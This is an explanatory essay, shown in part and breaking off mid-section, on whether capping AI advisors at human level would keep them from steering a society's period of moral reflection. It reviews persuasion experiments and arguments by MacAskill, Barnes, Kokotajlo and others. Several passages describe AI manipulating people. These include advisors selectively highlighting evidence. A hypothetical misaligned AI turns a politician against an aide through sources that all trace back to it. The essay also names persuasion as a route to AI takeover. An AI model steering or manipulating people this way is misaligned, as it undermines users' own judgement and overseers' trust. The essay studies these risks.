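# The persuasive power of human-level AI advisors in deliberation

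## Capped AI advisors, a period of reflection, and how persuasion is measured

A period of reflection is a time when a society puts off irreversible choices, such as settling other star systems, to work out what it values. Its best-known advocates, the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, call it the long reflection. Many people now expect superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within years, and some of them want a pause in AI development to leave time for such reflection. They also expect people to reflect with the help of AI advisors, which are systems that people consult on a question they must decide, and that answer but do not act for them. One proposal would cap these advisors at roughly human ability. It is far from obvious that this cap would stop them from steering the reflection they ought to inform.

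### What the reflection is for

In *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*, a 2018 Future of Life Institute interview, MacAskill observed that most people in most periods have held moral views that now look atrocious, and inferred that present views probably contain errors as large. So he distrusts any plan to build AI around whatever people currently want. A few centuries ago, he remarked, the same plan would have been "the white man's alignment problem", since "we" meant white men. His advice on the question of where society should head was to "punt it" by bringing the risk of extinction close to zero, then keeping as many options open as possible while people think.

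Estimates of how long the period of reflection would take vary widely. In *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, the economist Robin Hanson argues against the idea and quotes a definition that includes both Ord's "centuries (or more)" and MacAskill's million years.

The plan included AI from early on. MacAskill thought it would be reckless for a society with obedient AI systems to tell them to find out what is right and do it, though he is sympathetic to the view that moral truths exist. He preferred that the systems do moral philosophy and bring arguments to people, who would keep the judgement to themselves or hand it over only gradually. This works only if people can listen to an AI's argument and still judge it for themselves.

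Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that much moral disagreement may be disagreement about facts. For example, two people may differ over euthanasia only because they expect different consequences from legalising it. Other disputes may rest on reasoning errors that people would admit if shown them. Advanced AI could help with both, and could raise considerations that no human would have thought of, although Forethought doubts that everyone would then agree. Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, imagines a trusted, truth-oriented advisor for every person on Earth. It would serve the user's considered interest as a good lawyer serves a client, even when the user would rather hear flattery. According to Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast, hundreds of millions of people already turn to existing AI about matters as personal as therapy and political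 opinions.

### Why stop at human level

In February 2026 MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he favours a "pause at human level", a phrase he took from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He would slow or halt progress when AI systems begin to do AI research, because development could then be at its fastest and most dangerous, and people would have capable AI to help them. Researchers could also study the last generation of systems before the dangerous one. He opposes a halt to new training runs today because less scrupulous developers would use the time to catch up.

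*AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, gives the fullest picture of a world that caps AI at about human level. The project recommends this course and calls it Plan A. The United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Around 2035, according to the commentary *Plan A by AI 2040*, growth in AI's cognitive abilities nearly stops, at a level where AI matches top human experts at almost all tasks. That leaves five years for reflection, which is very short by Ord's standards, but the plan allows the pause to continue if nobody has yet learned to make stronger systems safe. *AI 2040* puts the chance of anything like this happening at 5 to 20 percent.

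Even so, Plan A depicts an entire society rethinking its commitments with the help of AI assistants. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, predicted that political factions would dissolve and re-form, and that new ideologies would replace old ones, in response to ideas, many of which AI systems had discovered.

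The reasons MacAskill and Kokotajlo give for stopping at this level mostly concern control over AI and time to study it, rather than protecting people's judgement from their own advisors. Kokotajlo credited transparency rules and competition among many equivalent products with keeping companies in his scenario from manipulating elections, and compared the result to the ingredient label on food. The cap helps indirectly by giving other companies and countries time to catch up.

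Intuitively, a cap might still protect judgement directly. If an advisor reasons no better than a skilled human, some human can check its arguments. Above that level, checking may fail. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion by language models, Jones and Bergen (2024) note that developers can reward a model directly for changing people's minds. Researchers have used the same kind of training to build programs that play Go better than they do. Jones and Bergen suggest that applying it to persuasion could produce arguments that work on people in ways the developers cannot understand.

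### Four things that "human-level" can mean

"No more capable than a skilled human" could mean any of four rules, and a system can satisfy one of them while breaking the other three.

"Human-level" usually refers to general reasoning ability, meaning how hard a problem the system can solve. This is roughly what Plan A caps. Even in this sense the term is ambiguous, because a system that matches the best economist, the best biologist and the best historian has no human equal, even though it beats none of them in their own field.

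A cap might instead apply to **persuasive effect per conversation**, meaning how far one exchange shifts the average listener, compared with what a skilled human achieves in the same exchange. Reasoning ability does not determine this effect, since many brilliant people persuade nobody. A model can also be more persuasive than a human without reasoning better because, as Jones and Bergen point out, models have been exposed to far more facts and viewpoints than any individual has. In a conversation with a conspiracy believer, a model may already know that person's obscure variant of the theory and the standard replies to it, while a typical human would be hearing it for the first time. The only way to find out whether a system stays within this cap is to measure its effect on people, and current models already outdo expert human persuaders.

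**Throughput** is how much text a persuader produces in a given time. Kokotajlo describes assistants that think at a hundred times human speed. While a user spends a minute typing a question, such an assistant can do the equivalent of an hour and forty minutes of human thinking about its reply. The user still reads at human pace, so the extra speed goes partly into writing more text and partly into choosing the text better.

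Another factor is **reach**, the number of people one system talks to. A human advisor who holds eight conversations a day, 250 days a year, holds 2,000 a year. Two hundred million conversations a year would take a hundred thousand such advisors, who would have different blind spots and would often contradict one another. A single model can hold all of those conversations with the same slant. Robin McKenna bases his argument on reach in *Sophistry on Steroids?*, a draft paper on the ethics of persuasive AI. He relied on studies from 2023 and 2024 to conclude that AI was about as persuasive as people, which newer models have made out of date. His worry still applies because it concerns the quantity of persuasive material and the small number of actors with the means to produce it.

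Plan A limits each system's reasoning ability but leaves much more freedom in other respects. Its assistants are fast and outnumber humans. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2023) says superintelligent systems could run hundreds of times faster than people, take in vastly more data, and combine into aggregates larger and more effective than any human group. Apart from the last phrase, much of that description could also fit a world full of human-level reasoners.

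### Persuasion, manipulation, informing and steering

Writers disagree about what counts as persuasion. McKenna follows a tradition that limits the word to influence without coercion, force or manipulation. Jones and Bergen use it for any influence that works through a person's thinking and that the person could in principle resist, including both rational persuasion and manipulation. Their definition suits experiments better, because a model instructed to change someone's mind will probably mix fair and unfair means. Persuasion here therefore means changing what someone believes, values or does through communication, whether fairly or unfairly.

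Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. Jones and Bergen, drawing on Daniel Susser and colleagues, distinguish it from rational persuasion by how people see their change of view afterwards. People who were rationally persuaded understand how and why their view changed and can stand by the new one. Those who were manipulated may not notice, but feel "played" if they do.

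For the rational kind, McKenna takes up a definition by Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas. A rationally persuades B to adopt an attitude when

- A brings it about that B adopts the attitude;
- A does so only by giving B reasons for it;
- B adopts it because B recognises some of those reasons;
- A intends all of this.

The last condition is hard to apply to machines, since many philosophers doubt that AI systems have intentions. McKenna instead attributes the intention to the company or person who deploys the system.

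The four conditions do not require A to give the reasons on both sides. An advocate who presents ten true and relevant considerations for a policy, and omits twelve against it, can satisfy all four. Jones and Bergen cite the selective use of facts as one case where there is no clear line between rational persuasion and manipulation. For a period of reflection, it therefore matters more whether an advisor *informs* people, so that their views follow the reasons and evidence, or *steers* them, so that their views follow the direction the advisor favours, whatever the merits.

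An advisor can steer people in this sense without lying, having bad intentions, or even making an argument. McKenna describes a man so deferential to a political commentator that he believes higher taxes will harm the economy as soon as he learns that the commentator thinks so. McKenna does not call this persuasion, because he counts only intended influence and the commentator's is accidental. Yet a public that deferred to its advisors in this way would adopt whatever views the advisors happened to favor. MacAskill expects trust in AI advisors to grow over the years, and says that a handful of companies currently decide how those systems use their discretion.

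### Reversing the advisor's side

We can test whether an advisor informed or steered a person by asking whether the person would have moved as far the other way had the advisor been told to argue the other side. If so, the outcome depended on whoever chose the side. If the person would have ended up with much the same view either way, something other than the advisor's instructions explains the outcome, plausibly the merits of the question.

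Researchers have to run this comparison on groups, because a person who has heard one version can't hear the other without being influenced by the first. They can give some people an advisor that argues for a claim and give others the same advisor arguing against it. An everyday advisor has no assigned side, but its training may have left it with a lean, so the fair comparison is with a version trained to lean the other way.

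The result needs careful interpretation. If the evidence on a question is evenly balanced and each group hears an honest brief for one side, sensible people will move by similar amounts in opposite directions. The advisor has steered them, even though they responded to real reasons. An uneven result also does not prove that the advisor informed people. They may move readily towards a claim because it flatters them, or fail to move because they already agreed almost completely and had no room left on the scale.

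### How a persuasion experiment works

Researchers usually run a randomized experiment to measure how much a conversation changes people's views. Participants first rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assign each person to talk with a persuader or to join a control group, which discusses an unrelated subject or has no conversation. Everyone then rates the statement again. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average before the conversation, and the control group shows how much ratings change without persuasion.

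In a hypothetical study, four hundred people rate the statement "Humanity should send no settlers beyond the solar system for a hundred years." Half of them talk with a model that argues for it.

| | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Talked with the model | 50 | 61 |
| Control group | 50 | 52 |

The first group rose by 11 points, but the control group rose by 2 without hearing any argument. The effect of the conversation is therefore 61 − 52 = 9 percentage points (pp). This is an average change, not the share of people who changed their minds. It would be the same if all 200 people moved 9 points or if 30 people moved 60 points and the rest didn't move, though these outcomes would be very different for a society.

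Other studies use different scales, so researchers also divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely opinions vary in the sample. If the SD here is 30 points, the effect is 9 / 30 = 0.3 SD. A difference of 0.45 on a seven-point scale, with an SD of 1.5, would also be 0.3 SD. But the converted figure depends on how much opinions vary in the sample as well as on how far people moved. The same 9 points would be 0.5 SD in a sample with an SD of 18.

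Chance also affects the measured difference. With 200 people in each group and a standard deviation of 30, the standard error of the difference is 30 × √(2/200) = 3 points, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 15 points. Adjusting for each person's first rating narrows this range. If ratings before and after correlate at 0.8, the adjustment cuts the standard error to 1.8 points and the range to roughly 5.5 to 12.5.

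Suppose another 200 people talk with the same model arguing *against* the statement. *F* is the effect of the model arguing for it and *A* is the effect of the model arguing against it, both measured from the control group. Half the gap between them, (*F* − *A*)/2, is the pull, which follows the model's instructions. Their average, (*F* + *A*)/2, is the common movement, which happens whichever side the model takes. If the new group ends at 43, then *A* is −9, the pull is 9 points and the common movement is zero. If the group ends at 51, then *A* is −1, the pull is 5 points and the common movement is 4 points towards the statement.

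Those 4 points might reflect the merits of the case, or they might come from thinking about the subject for ten minutes, which a control group chatting about something else did not do. Researchers cannot use averages of this kind to determine why anyone's view shifted, so they cannot distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation. They also cannot determine whether people ended up closer to the truth unless they know the correct answers, which nobody does for questions of ultimate value.

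Some participants also guess what the experimenter hopes to see and rate accordingly, and a rating requires no commitment, unlike a vote or a donation. A second rating taken minutes after the conversation is weak evidence of what participants will think a month later, let alone after years with a trusted advisor. The design also needs a control group that the persuader has not influenced, and no such group would exist in a society where nearly everyone consults the same few systems and talks to one another.

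## Four views on whether a human-level cap protects reflection

People disagree about what a human-level cap has to prevent, and until they agree, experiments like these can't count for or against it. Some fear only advisors more persuasive than any human. Others think an advisor of ordinary skill could do the harm if enough people trusted it. Sceptics doubt that skill at arguing matters much outside the laboratory, and a few writers would like advisors to change more minds. Hardly any of these people were writing about a capped period of reflection, so we have to infer what their arguments imply about one.

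### Human-level persuasion is a familiar danger

Nobody seems to have defended in print the exact claim that capping AI at human level would stop advisors from steering people. We have to reconstruct the case, mostly from the arguments of people who want to stop short of superintelligence for other reasons. The most useful source is Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute.

Aguirre's main reason is the size of the gap between people and a superintelligence. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he compared people trying to control such a system to a fern trying to control General Motors, because it would outstrip them in speed, complexity and depth. The same gap would keep people from checking its arguments. When a peer makes an argument, they can ask for the premises, look up the facts, sleep on it, and try it on a friend who is just as clever. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and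 Woodside, 2023), an analysis of how AI might change persuasion, predicts that as AI systems grow more powerful, people will find it harder to verify what the systems tell them and may end up trusting other AI systems to do it. A cap might keep people from reaching that point.

Societies also have long experience with gifted advocates. Burtell and Woodside observe that people have had thousands of years to learn one another's failings, partly through stories, and have developed laws, social norms and markets to contain them. In court, a brilliant barrister faces an opposing barrister, and regulators punish deceptive advertising. Demagogues still succeed occasionally, but none has persuaded the whole world to adopt the same beliefs.

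In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes gives a biological reason for confidence, although she is worried overall. Our ancestors gained from manipulating others and from resisting manipulation, so natural selection should have left few easy ways for an untrusted stranger to take over someone's beliefs. Deliberate attempts to find such ways, including the CIA's MKUltra programme, had little success. Defences that evolved against human persuaders ought to work best against persuaders of human skill, but how well they would work against more skilled ones is unknown.

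Linch (2026), writing for Forethought, argues in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* that the worst danger starts above the human range. Linch ranks human persuaders from median humans, to median professionals at their own job, to peak humans, such as Bill Clinton in face-to-face politics or Zhou Enlai in diplomacy. A superhuman persuader would be meaningfully better than the peak in several important ways, but would not need anything like hypnosis. Linch thinks persuasion at this level is key to many of the earliest and most likely routes to AI takeover. But Linch does not consider the range below it safe either. Peak-human persuasion could entrench preferences that a better process of reflection would not have produced, since an AI, unlike Clinton, could talk to many people at once.

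Aguirre's proposal is stricter than a human-level cap. He calls "human-level" a problematic standard because it doesn't specify which humans or which abilities. He would keep developers from combining high intelligence with high autonomy and broad generality, and would limit the computing power used to train and run AI, partly so that systems cannot operate too quickly. Limiting computing power would restrain throughput, which a cap on reasoning ability would not. In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 podcast episode *Why we should build AI tools not AI replacements with Anthony Aguirre*, he also discussed how races for users' attention and attachment can undermine human agency, and argued for purpose-built tools instead. An AI companion that people had grown fond of could stay within a cap on reasoning ability and still be the kind of product he opposes.

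The courtroom comparison has a weakness. Jurors know they are listening to an advocate, and they hear from the other side. An advisor is in the position of a client's own lawyer, whom the client does not normally cross-examine.

### An advisor of ordinary skill may be enough

An AI system is aligned in the narrow sense if it does what its operators intend, so an aligned advisor still argues for whatever they want. Barnes suspects that the bigger risks from persuasive technology arise in a society that has solved alignment in this sense but is not yet "philosophically competent" enough to keep persuasion from distorting its reflection.

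Her argument does not depend on superhuman skill. She thinks political persuasion has small effects today largely because it involves little personal contact, such as a few minutes with a canvasser. She imagines an AI companion that someone grows attached to over several months, and that then influences their opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would, but with opinions chosen by somebody else. She also imagines an assistant that is right about everyday matters users can check, so they come to trust it on matters they can't check and let it summarise the news for them. In 2021 she gave each of these a 30 percent chance of becoming possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods, and called the numbers "very made-up". Her point about evolved defences offers little reassurance here, because it concerns short encounters with people one has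 no reason to trust.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a 2026 essay, develops the point about trust with the example of a politician who once ignored an AI's warning about infrastructure, after which the state spent $40 million on emergency repairs. When the AI later suggests that a longtime aide is disloyal, the politician has good reason to listen. Staff reports, a think-tank study and letters from constituents all seem to confirm the suggestion, though they trace back to the same AI. The AI may not have to lie, because it can highlight some of the evidence and ignore the rest. The essay concerns systems far above human ability, but a merely competent advisor would earn trust in the same way.

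A cap on general ability might also fail to cap persuasive skill. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped write *AI 2040*, argued in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools* (2020) that a system can become a strong persuader without being generally intelligent. Barnes adds that persuasion is easy to train. A developer can reward it just by asking people whether they changed their minds, whereas rewarding correct explanations takes experts who can recognise them. By her calculation, $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute conversations with people paid $20 an hour. A period of reflection would consist largely of philosophy, and one reader replied that the gap in difficulty must be widest there. People can report that a philosophical argument convinced them as easily as any other, but nobody has much idea what makes one correct.

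Searching for arguments also gives a machine an advantage that has little to do with how well it reasons. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) proves that finding a persuasive message is NP-hard, or at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Adopting a message that somebody else has found is easy. If sixty true facts bear on a question and a reply has room for ten, there are about 75 billion possible selections. A human speaker tries out a handful of them, and the listener sees one. As Burtell and Woodside note, an AI system can draft many replies and send the one most likely to work, like a politician with a team of speechwriters. A human might be able to write any one of those drafts.

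Small advantages in persuasion can add up. Kokotajlo thinks it would be "a big deal" if a tool made an ideology's ideas spread 10 percent faster. If two ideas start level and one spreads 10 percent more at every retelling, it is 2.6 times as common after ten retellings. He labelled his post speculation and expected gradual change rather than mass insanity. Burtell and Woodside also see danger within the human range. They worry about systems more persuasive than 99 percent of humans, though tens of millions of people would still be more persuasive than those systems. If such machines held most of society's persuasive power, human beliefs could come to follow those of the machines or of the few people who run them.

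The computer scientist Wei Dai, whom Kokotajlo quotes, expects AI systems that will produce the most convincing arguments for any conclusion, including a moral one, for a target audience. Once they exist, he thinks, nobody could join a discussion without risking their values. Another writer quoted in the post suggests that people might defend themselves by ignoring arguments and judging whether the speaker seems friendly. This would protect them from manipulation but also end reflection by argument.

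Kokotajlo thought it possible but unlikely that the truth would prevail if every side had equally good tools, since the internet had not had that effect. He allowed that the right rules of debate might bring it about in some areas, and the transparency rules in *AI 2040* look like an attempt to set such rules. A direct limit on persuasion would be difficult to write because, as Burtell and Woodside point out, almost anything can persuade. They give the example of the Thai government's support for Thai restaurants abroad. A ban would therefore either prohibit much of AI or leave many loopholes. Barnes guessed in 2021 that the whole threat from persuasion was about a tenth as large as that from the usual alignment failures.

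### People have to be listening

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Felix Simon (2026), who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, accepts the experiments in which chatbots changed people's opinions. But he calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He argues that outside the laboratory a persuader must first get someone's attention, which is difficult, and then shift a view the person already holds, which is harder. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that a political campaign would spend $48 to $75 for each voter it persuaded with a language model, against $100 by traditional methods. The campaign saves only a quarter to a half of its money even though the model's labour costs almost nothing, presumably because the campaign still has to pay to reach people.

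Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion". The participants have volunteered their attention, whereas a canvasser has to win it, and their willingness to take part suggests that they don't hold their beliefs very strongly. The model can also write long, coherent paragraphs, and people treat it as a trustworthy source by default. Tadepalli looked for AI's influence in elections and on social media, found hardly any, and concluded that the laboratory results do not carry over. He considers this informative about AI in general, because persuasion is one of the few tasks without a clear right answer where real-world events can show whether a test was meaningful.

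A hypothetical example shows how much attention matters. A campaign sends messages to 10,000 people, and 200 of them get into a conversation that moves each by 10 points on a 100-point scale. The average change across all 10,000 is 0.2 points. A persuader twice as skilled would raise it to 0.4, but if 8,000 people had the conversation, the average change would be 8 points with no gain in skill.

Other writers partly support the sceptics. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) rates current systems between the median human and the median professional when persuasion includes building relationships and reshaping what groups believe. Linch gives more weight to AI's modest real-world effects than to the experiments. In the later article, Linch adds that industries which depend on persuasion have adopted language models at about the normal rate for office work,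 whereas software engineers adopted them very quickly. Barnes found that only about 5 percent of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. She also suspects that many professed beliefs are signals of group membership, which may be easier to change but have less influence on what people do. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) argues, after testing chatbots in the field, that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

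If Simon and Tadepalli are right, an advisor's persuasive skill seldom decides the outcome. People's inattention and settled opinions would protect them with or without a cap on that skill.

However, a period of reflection would weaken both protections. People would consult their advisors by choice, perhaps every day for years, and trust them because they had been useful. They would have no settled opinion to defend on many of the questions, since few people today have a firm view on how many people should exist or what anyone would owe to a digital mind. Tadepalli also confines his argument to direct communication and sets aside cases such as an AI that controls a platform and manipulates its recommendations. An assistant that chooses which news its user sees is closer to the AI that controls a platform. The sceptics could answer that a user can still close the window or ask a rival system,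 and that somebody with a religion or a political philosophy brings firm opinions even to a new question.

### Good advisors ought to change minds

A person would gain little from a period of reflection that changed none of their opinions. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, considers it good news that models change minds by giving people information. He also sees the need for trust as a safeguard. He expects that if models began giving people made-up facts, people would trust them less and the models would lose their influence.

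Damon Binder, in *Persuasion as Market Making* (2026), thinks most persuasion already works through true reasons, because the easiest way to get someone to do something is to show that it is in their interest, and that is easiest when it really is. Binder compares the persuader to a market maker, a trader who buys from people who want to sell now, sells later to people who want to buy, and keeps a small margin, so that everyone gains. An AI system could be better than any human at finding actions that benefit both the listener and itself or its owner, so honest persuasion alone could make it superhumanly persuasive. If so, a cap on persuasive effect would suppress good reasons along with tricks. Binder's picture also allows an advisor to steer people honestly. Out of twenty actions that would benefit a user, it could recommend only the three that also benefit its owner, and support each with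 accurate evidence.

Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill give the fullest account of how AI advice could help moral thinking, in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*. They say it could help with mistakes of fact and reasoning, but they also consider whether moral philosophy is simply too hard for humans. They quote Nick Bostrom, who compared celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do it at all. If he is right, an advisor capped at human level would also be barely able to do moral philosophy. Without the cap, advisors might be less biased than the wisest humans, and might simulate how a person's views would develop over millions of years of thought from many starting points.

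Persuasive advisors might matter most to those who cannot argue for themselves. Moorhouse and MacAskill attribute much past moral progress to groups that campaigned on their own behalf. Chickens cannot campaign, and a company could design digital minds that never complain. An advisor could raise their interests with people who would otherwise never think of them. Moorhouse and MacAskill's account suggests that a cap could sacrifice some of this advocacy, but this does not lead them to oppose one, and MacAskill favours a pause at human level.

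Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt, however, that even superintelligent advice would bring people to agree. Much of today's agreement concerns goods such as health and wealth, which help with almost any goal. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values only the satisfaction of preferences both want to cure diseases. If each could pursue their ideal to its limit, the first might aim for undifferentiated bliss in which people have hardly any preferences left, and the second would find little value in that. People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare them to walkers who are still close together because they have gone only ten metres from the same spot. Two walkers who set off ten degrees apart are less than two metres apart after ten metres, but more than 17 miles apart after a hundred miles.

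Their deeper reason comes from the dispute over whether moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks. If such truths exist, the correct view would probably strike most people as alien, and they might avoid learning it, or learn it and carry on as before. If no such truths exist, people have no correct view to converge on. Even two people who became classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, would still have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences are best, and which kinds of brain or machine produce them most efficiently. Each person also has to choose a way of reflecting, which means deciding how much to trust intuition over simplicity and which arguments to find persuasive.

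Correcting errors is therefore an incomplete remedy. Even if every fact is right and every inference valid, an advisor that influences which arguments a person finds persuasive can influence that person's conclusions, including those about ultimate value.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also give reasons to think that many people would resist. Politicians tend to choose advisors who share their worldview, and ask them how to carry it out rather than whether it is mistaken. An argument that would convince someone after a million years of thought may do nothing in an afternoon, just as an afternoon would not be enough to explain online privacy to a Sumerian priest. But they also raise the possibility of "epistemic black holes", ideas so potent that most people who consider them adopt them and can never give them up. An advisor free to raise any consideration might lead its users into one, perhaps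 without intending to.

### Six questions in dispute

Much of this disagreement turns on matters that researchers can at least partly measure.

1. Do current models persuade better than people? Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that they do in conversation, which is awkward for anyone who expects a cap to keep persuasion within familiar bounds.
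2. What makes them persuasive? If it is superior reasoning, a cap on reasoning would remove the advantage. If it is speed, volume or special training, the cap might leave most of it in place.
3. Does an advisor become more persuasive when it knows the person? After years of use, an assistant would know far more about its user than any canvasser could.
4. Do the effects last, and do they appear when people use AI for their own purposes? Simon and Tadepalli expect much smaller effects there than in experiments, while Barnes expects influence to build up as people spend more time with AI.
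5. Do persuasive advisors leave people better informed? Stafford's optimism depends on it, and so does the claim that a cap would cost society some of its understanding.
6. What happens when a whole society consults the same few advisors? Kokotajlo feared a world with fewer and more powerful ideologies, which could arise even if no single conversation had much effect.

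## Do current models persuade better than people?

In early 2025, the evidence suggested that language models and people were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) covered experiments up to May of that year that directly compared the two. Across the seven eligible studies, with 17,422 participants, the average difference was close to zero. Researchers have since tested newer models against better-prepared people, usually in live conversation, and the models have mostly been more persuasive.

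### Why the early studies averaged out to a tie

Hölbling and colleagues put every result on a common scale using Hedges' *g*, which is the SD effect with human persuaders in place of the control group and a slight correction for small samples. The pooled value was 0.02, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30, the models were 0.6 points ahead of people, and the true figure could plausibly be anything from 1.4 points behind to 2.8 points ahead.

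Hölbling and colleagues estimated that about 76 percent of the variation in individual results reflected real differences between the experiments rather than chance. The experiments differed partly in what they measured. In one, participants rated how effective they found some pro-vaccination messages, which doesn't show that the messages changed anyone's mind. In another, researchers counted how often people taking a quiz chose the answer that a chat partner recommended. The models ranged from GPT-3, from 2020, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 2025. Seven of the twelve comparisons used a single written message, and the other five used a conversation, in which a model can respond to what the other person says.

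The model, the format and the topic had no clear effect when Hölbling and colleagues tested them one at a time. Together, they accounted for 82 percent of the variation between studies, and models did about half a standard deviation better, relative to people, in conversations than in single messages. But the combined analysis estimated six numbers from twelve results, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may have fitted noise. With so few studies, it can also hardly separate the effect of the format from the effects of the model and the topic. Every result for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 came from single messages, and every result for Claude came from conversations. GPT-4 appeared in both formats, but its single messages were about health and its conversations about politics. The analysis also ranks the GPT-3 family above GPT-4, which is hard to believe.

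So the tie is an average over mostly old models, many of which wrote only a paragraph or two. It also depends on which people the models were compared with, as an experiment with GPT-4 in late 2023 shows. The model is now outdated, but the problem with the benchmark remains. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) showed 4,955 Americans short messages for or against the claims that vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics, that deportations are a good solution to illegal immigration, and that US elections are rigged. Eight professional political consultants wrote some of the messages. GPT-4 wrote the rest, sometimes while playing a partisan Democrat or Republican.

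When GPT-4 adopted the language and beliefs of the reader's own party, its messages were on average not significantly more persuasive than its ordinary ones. Readers identified the party it was imitating only 46 percent of the time.

On the three right-leaning positions, GPT-4 playing a member of the reader's party beat the consultants by 4.9 to 6.7 points on a 100-point scale. On the three left-leaning positions, the differences were under two points and could easily have been chance. All eight consultants were Democrats, so they probably believed their left-leaning messages and may have been worse at arguing for positions they rejected. They did not obviously put less effort into the right-leaning messages, which were about as long as the left-leaning ones. They were also writing in an unfamiliar format, since political consultants don't usually write paragraphs of under 200 words and often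 spend weeks on a message as a team.

### A quiz with right answers

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid human persuaders for success to give them a reason to try. An earlier version of this experiment was one of the seven in the meta-analysis. The researchers recruited 1,242 people online, and 888 of them took a ten-question quiz in which they could earn money for correct answers. Each question had two possible answers and concerned trivia, an illusion or a forecast. Of the quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader, and 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model.

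For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for either the correct or the incorrect answer. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI, and that the partner's advice might not help.

Quiz takers chose the answer Claude recommended 67.5 percent of the time, compared with 59.9 percent for the answer human persuaders recommended. Claude's lead was 3.5 percentage points when it argued for correct answers and 10.3 when it argued for incorrect ones. Persuasion greatly raised quiz takers' accuracy when the recommended answer was correct and greatly lowered it when the answer was incorrect.

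| Correct answers (%) | Persuader argued for the correct answer | Persuader argued for the incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4 | 55.1 |
| Human persuader | 78.0 | 62.4 |

People working alone got 70.2 percent right. Claude raised that figure by 12.2 points when it argued for the truth and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued against the truth.

Because the persuaders argued both sides, these figures allow the reversal test described earlier. Claude's pull, the part of its effect that followed its instructions, was (12.2 + 15.1)/2, or about 13.7 points. The common movement, the part that was the same whichever side it argued, was (12.2 − 15.1)/2, or about −1.5 points. For the human persuaders, the pull was 7.8 points and the common movement was zero. Nearly all of the persuaders' effect therefore depended on which side they were assigned, even though every question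 had a correct answer.

This calculation slightly understates how persuasive Claude was when it argued for the truth, because accuracy had much more room to fall than to rise. Without Claude, 70.2 percent of people would have answered correctly, so at most 29.8 percent could have switched to the correct answer. Claude persuaded 41 percent of that smaller group, and it misled about 22 percent of those who would have been right on their own. By this measure, Claude was considerably more persuasive when it argued for the truth.

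Liu and colleagues ran a follow-up with DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, and replaced the forecasting questions with ones about finance and conspiracy theories. The follow-up had no human persuaders, so they compared DeepSeek with the humans from the first quiz, using only the trivia and illusion questions that the two quizzes shared. DeepSeek had a clear lead only when it was deceiving people, by 6.5 points. When it argued for correct answers, its 2.1-point lead could be due to chance. Almost everyone followed a truthful persuader on these questions, so DeepSeek had little room to do better. This is weaker evidence than the comparison with Claude because the researchers didn't randomly assign people between the two quizzes.

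Claude's advantage also shrank during the quiz. It began at about 13 points and fell by roughly one point per question, mostly because people stopped believing Claude when it argued for wrong answers. Quiz takers who stayed at least 80 percent confident of the correct answer while Claude argued against it followed its recommendations 72.6 percent of the time before this happened and 60.5 percent afterwards. Human persuaders saw no such drop. This partly supports Stafford's hope that people will stop trusting a model that misleads them, but they first have to notice that it has, which is harder on questions without known answers.

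Claude wrote about 70 words per question, while the human persuaders wrote about 14. Claude also used more words that express total certainty, such as "completely", and a statistical analysis linked those words to part of its lead. But DeepSeek used them even more often and persuaded fewer people, so they probably don't explain the whole lead. The human persuaders were also weak opponents, since they wrote so little and stood to earn only a small bonus.

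### Champions and canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with expert human persuaders in a paper that appeared in June 2026 and that they have since revised. It reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. The first three experiments measured opinions on ten British policy proposals, such as raising the state pension age, allowing more immigration and abolishing the two-child benefit cap. Participants rated their agreement before and after a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, without knowing whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something non-political.

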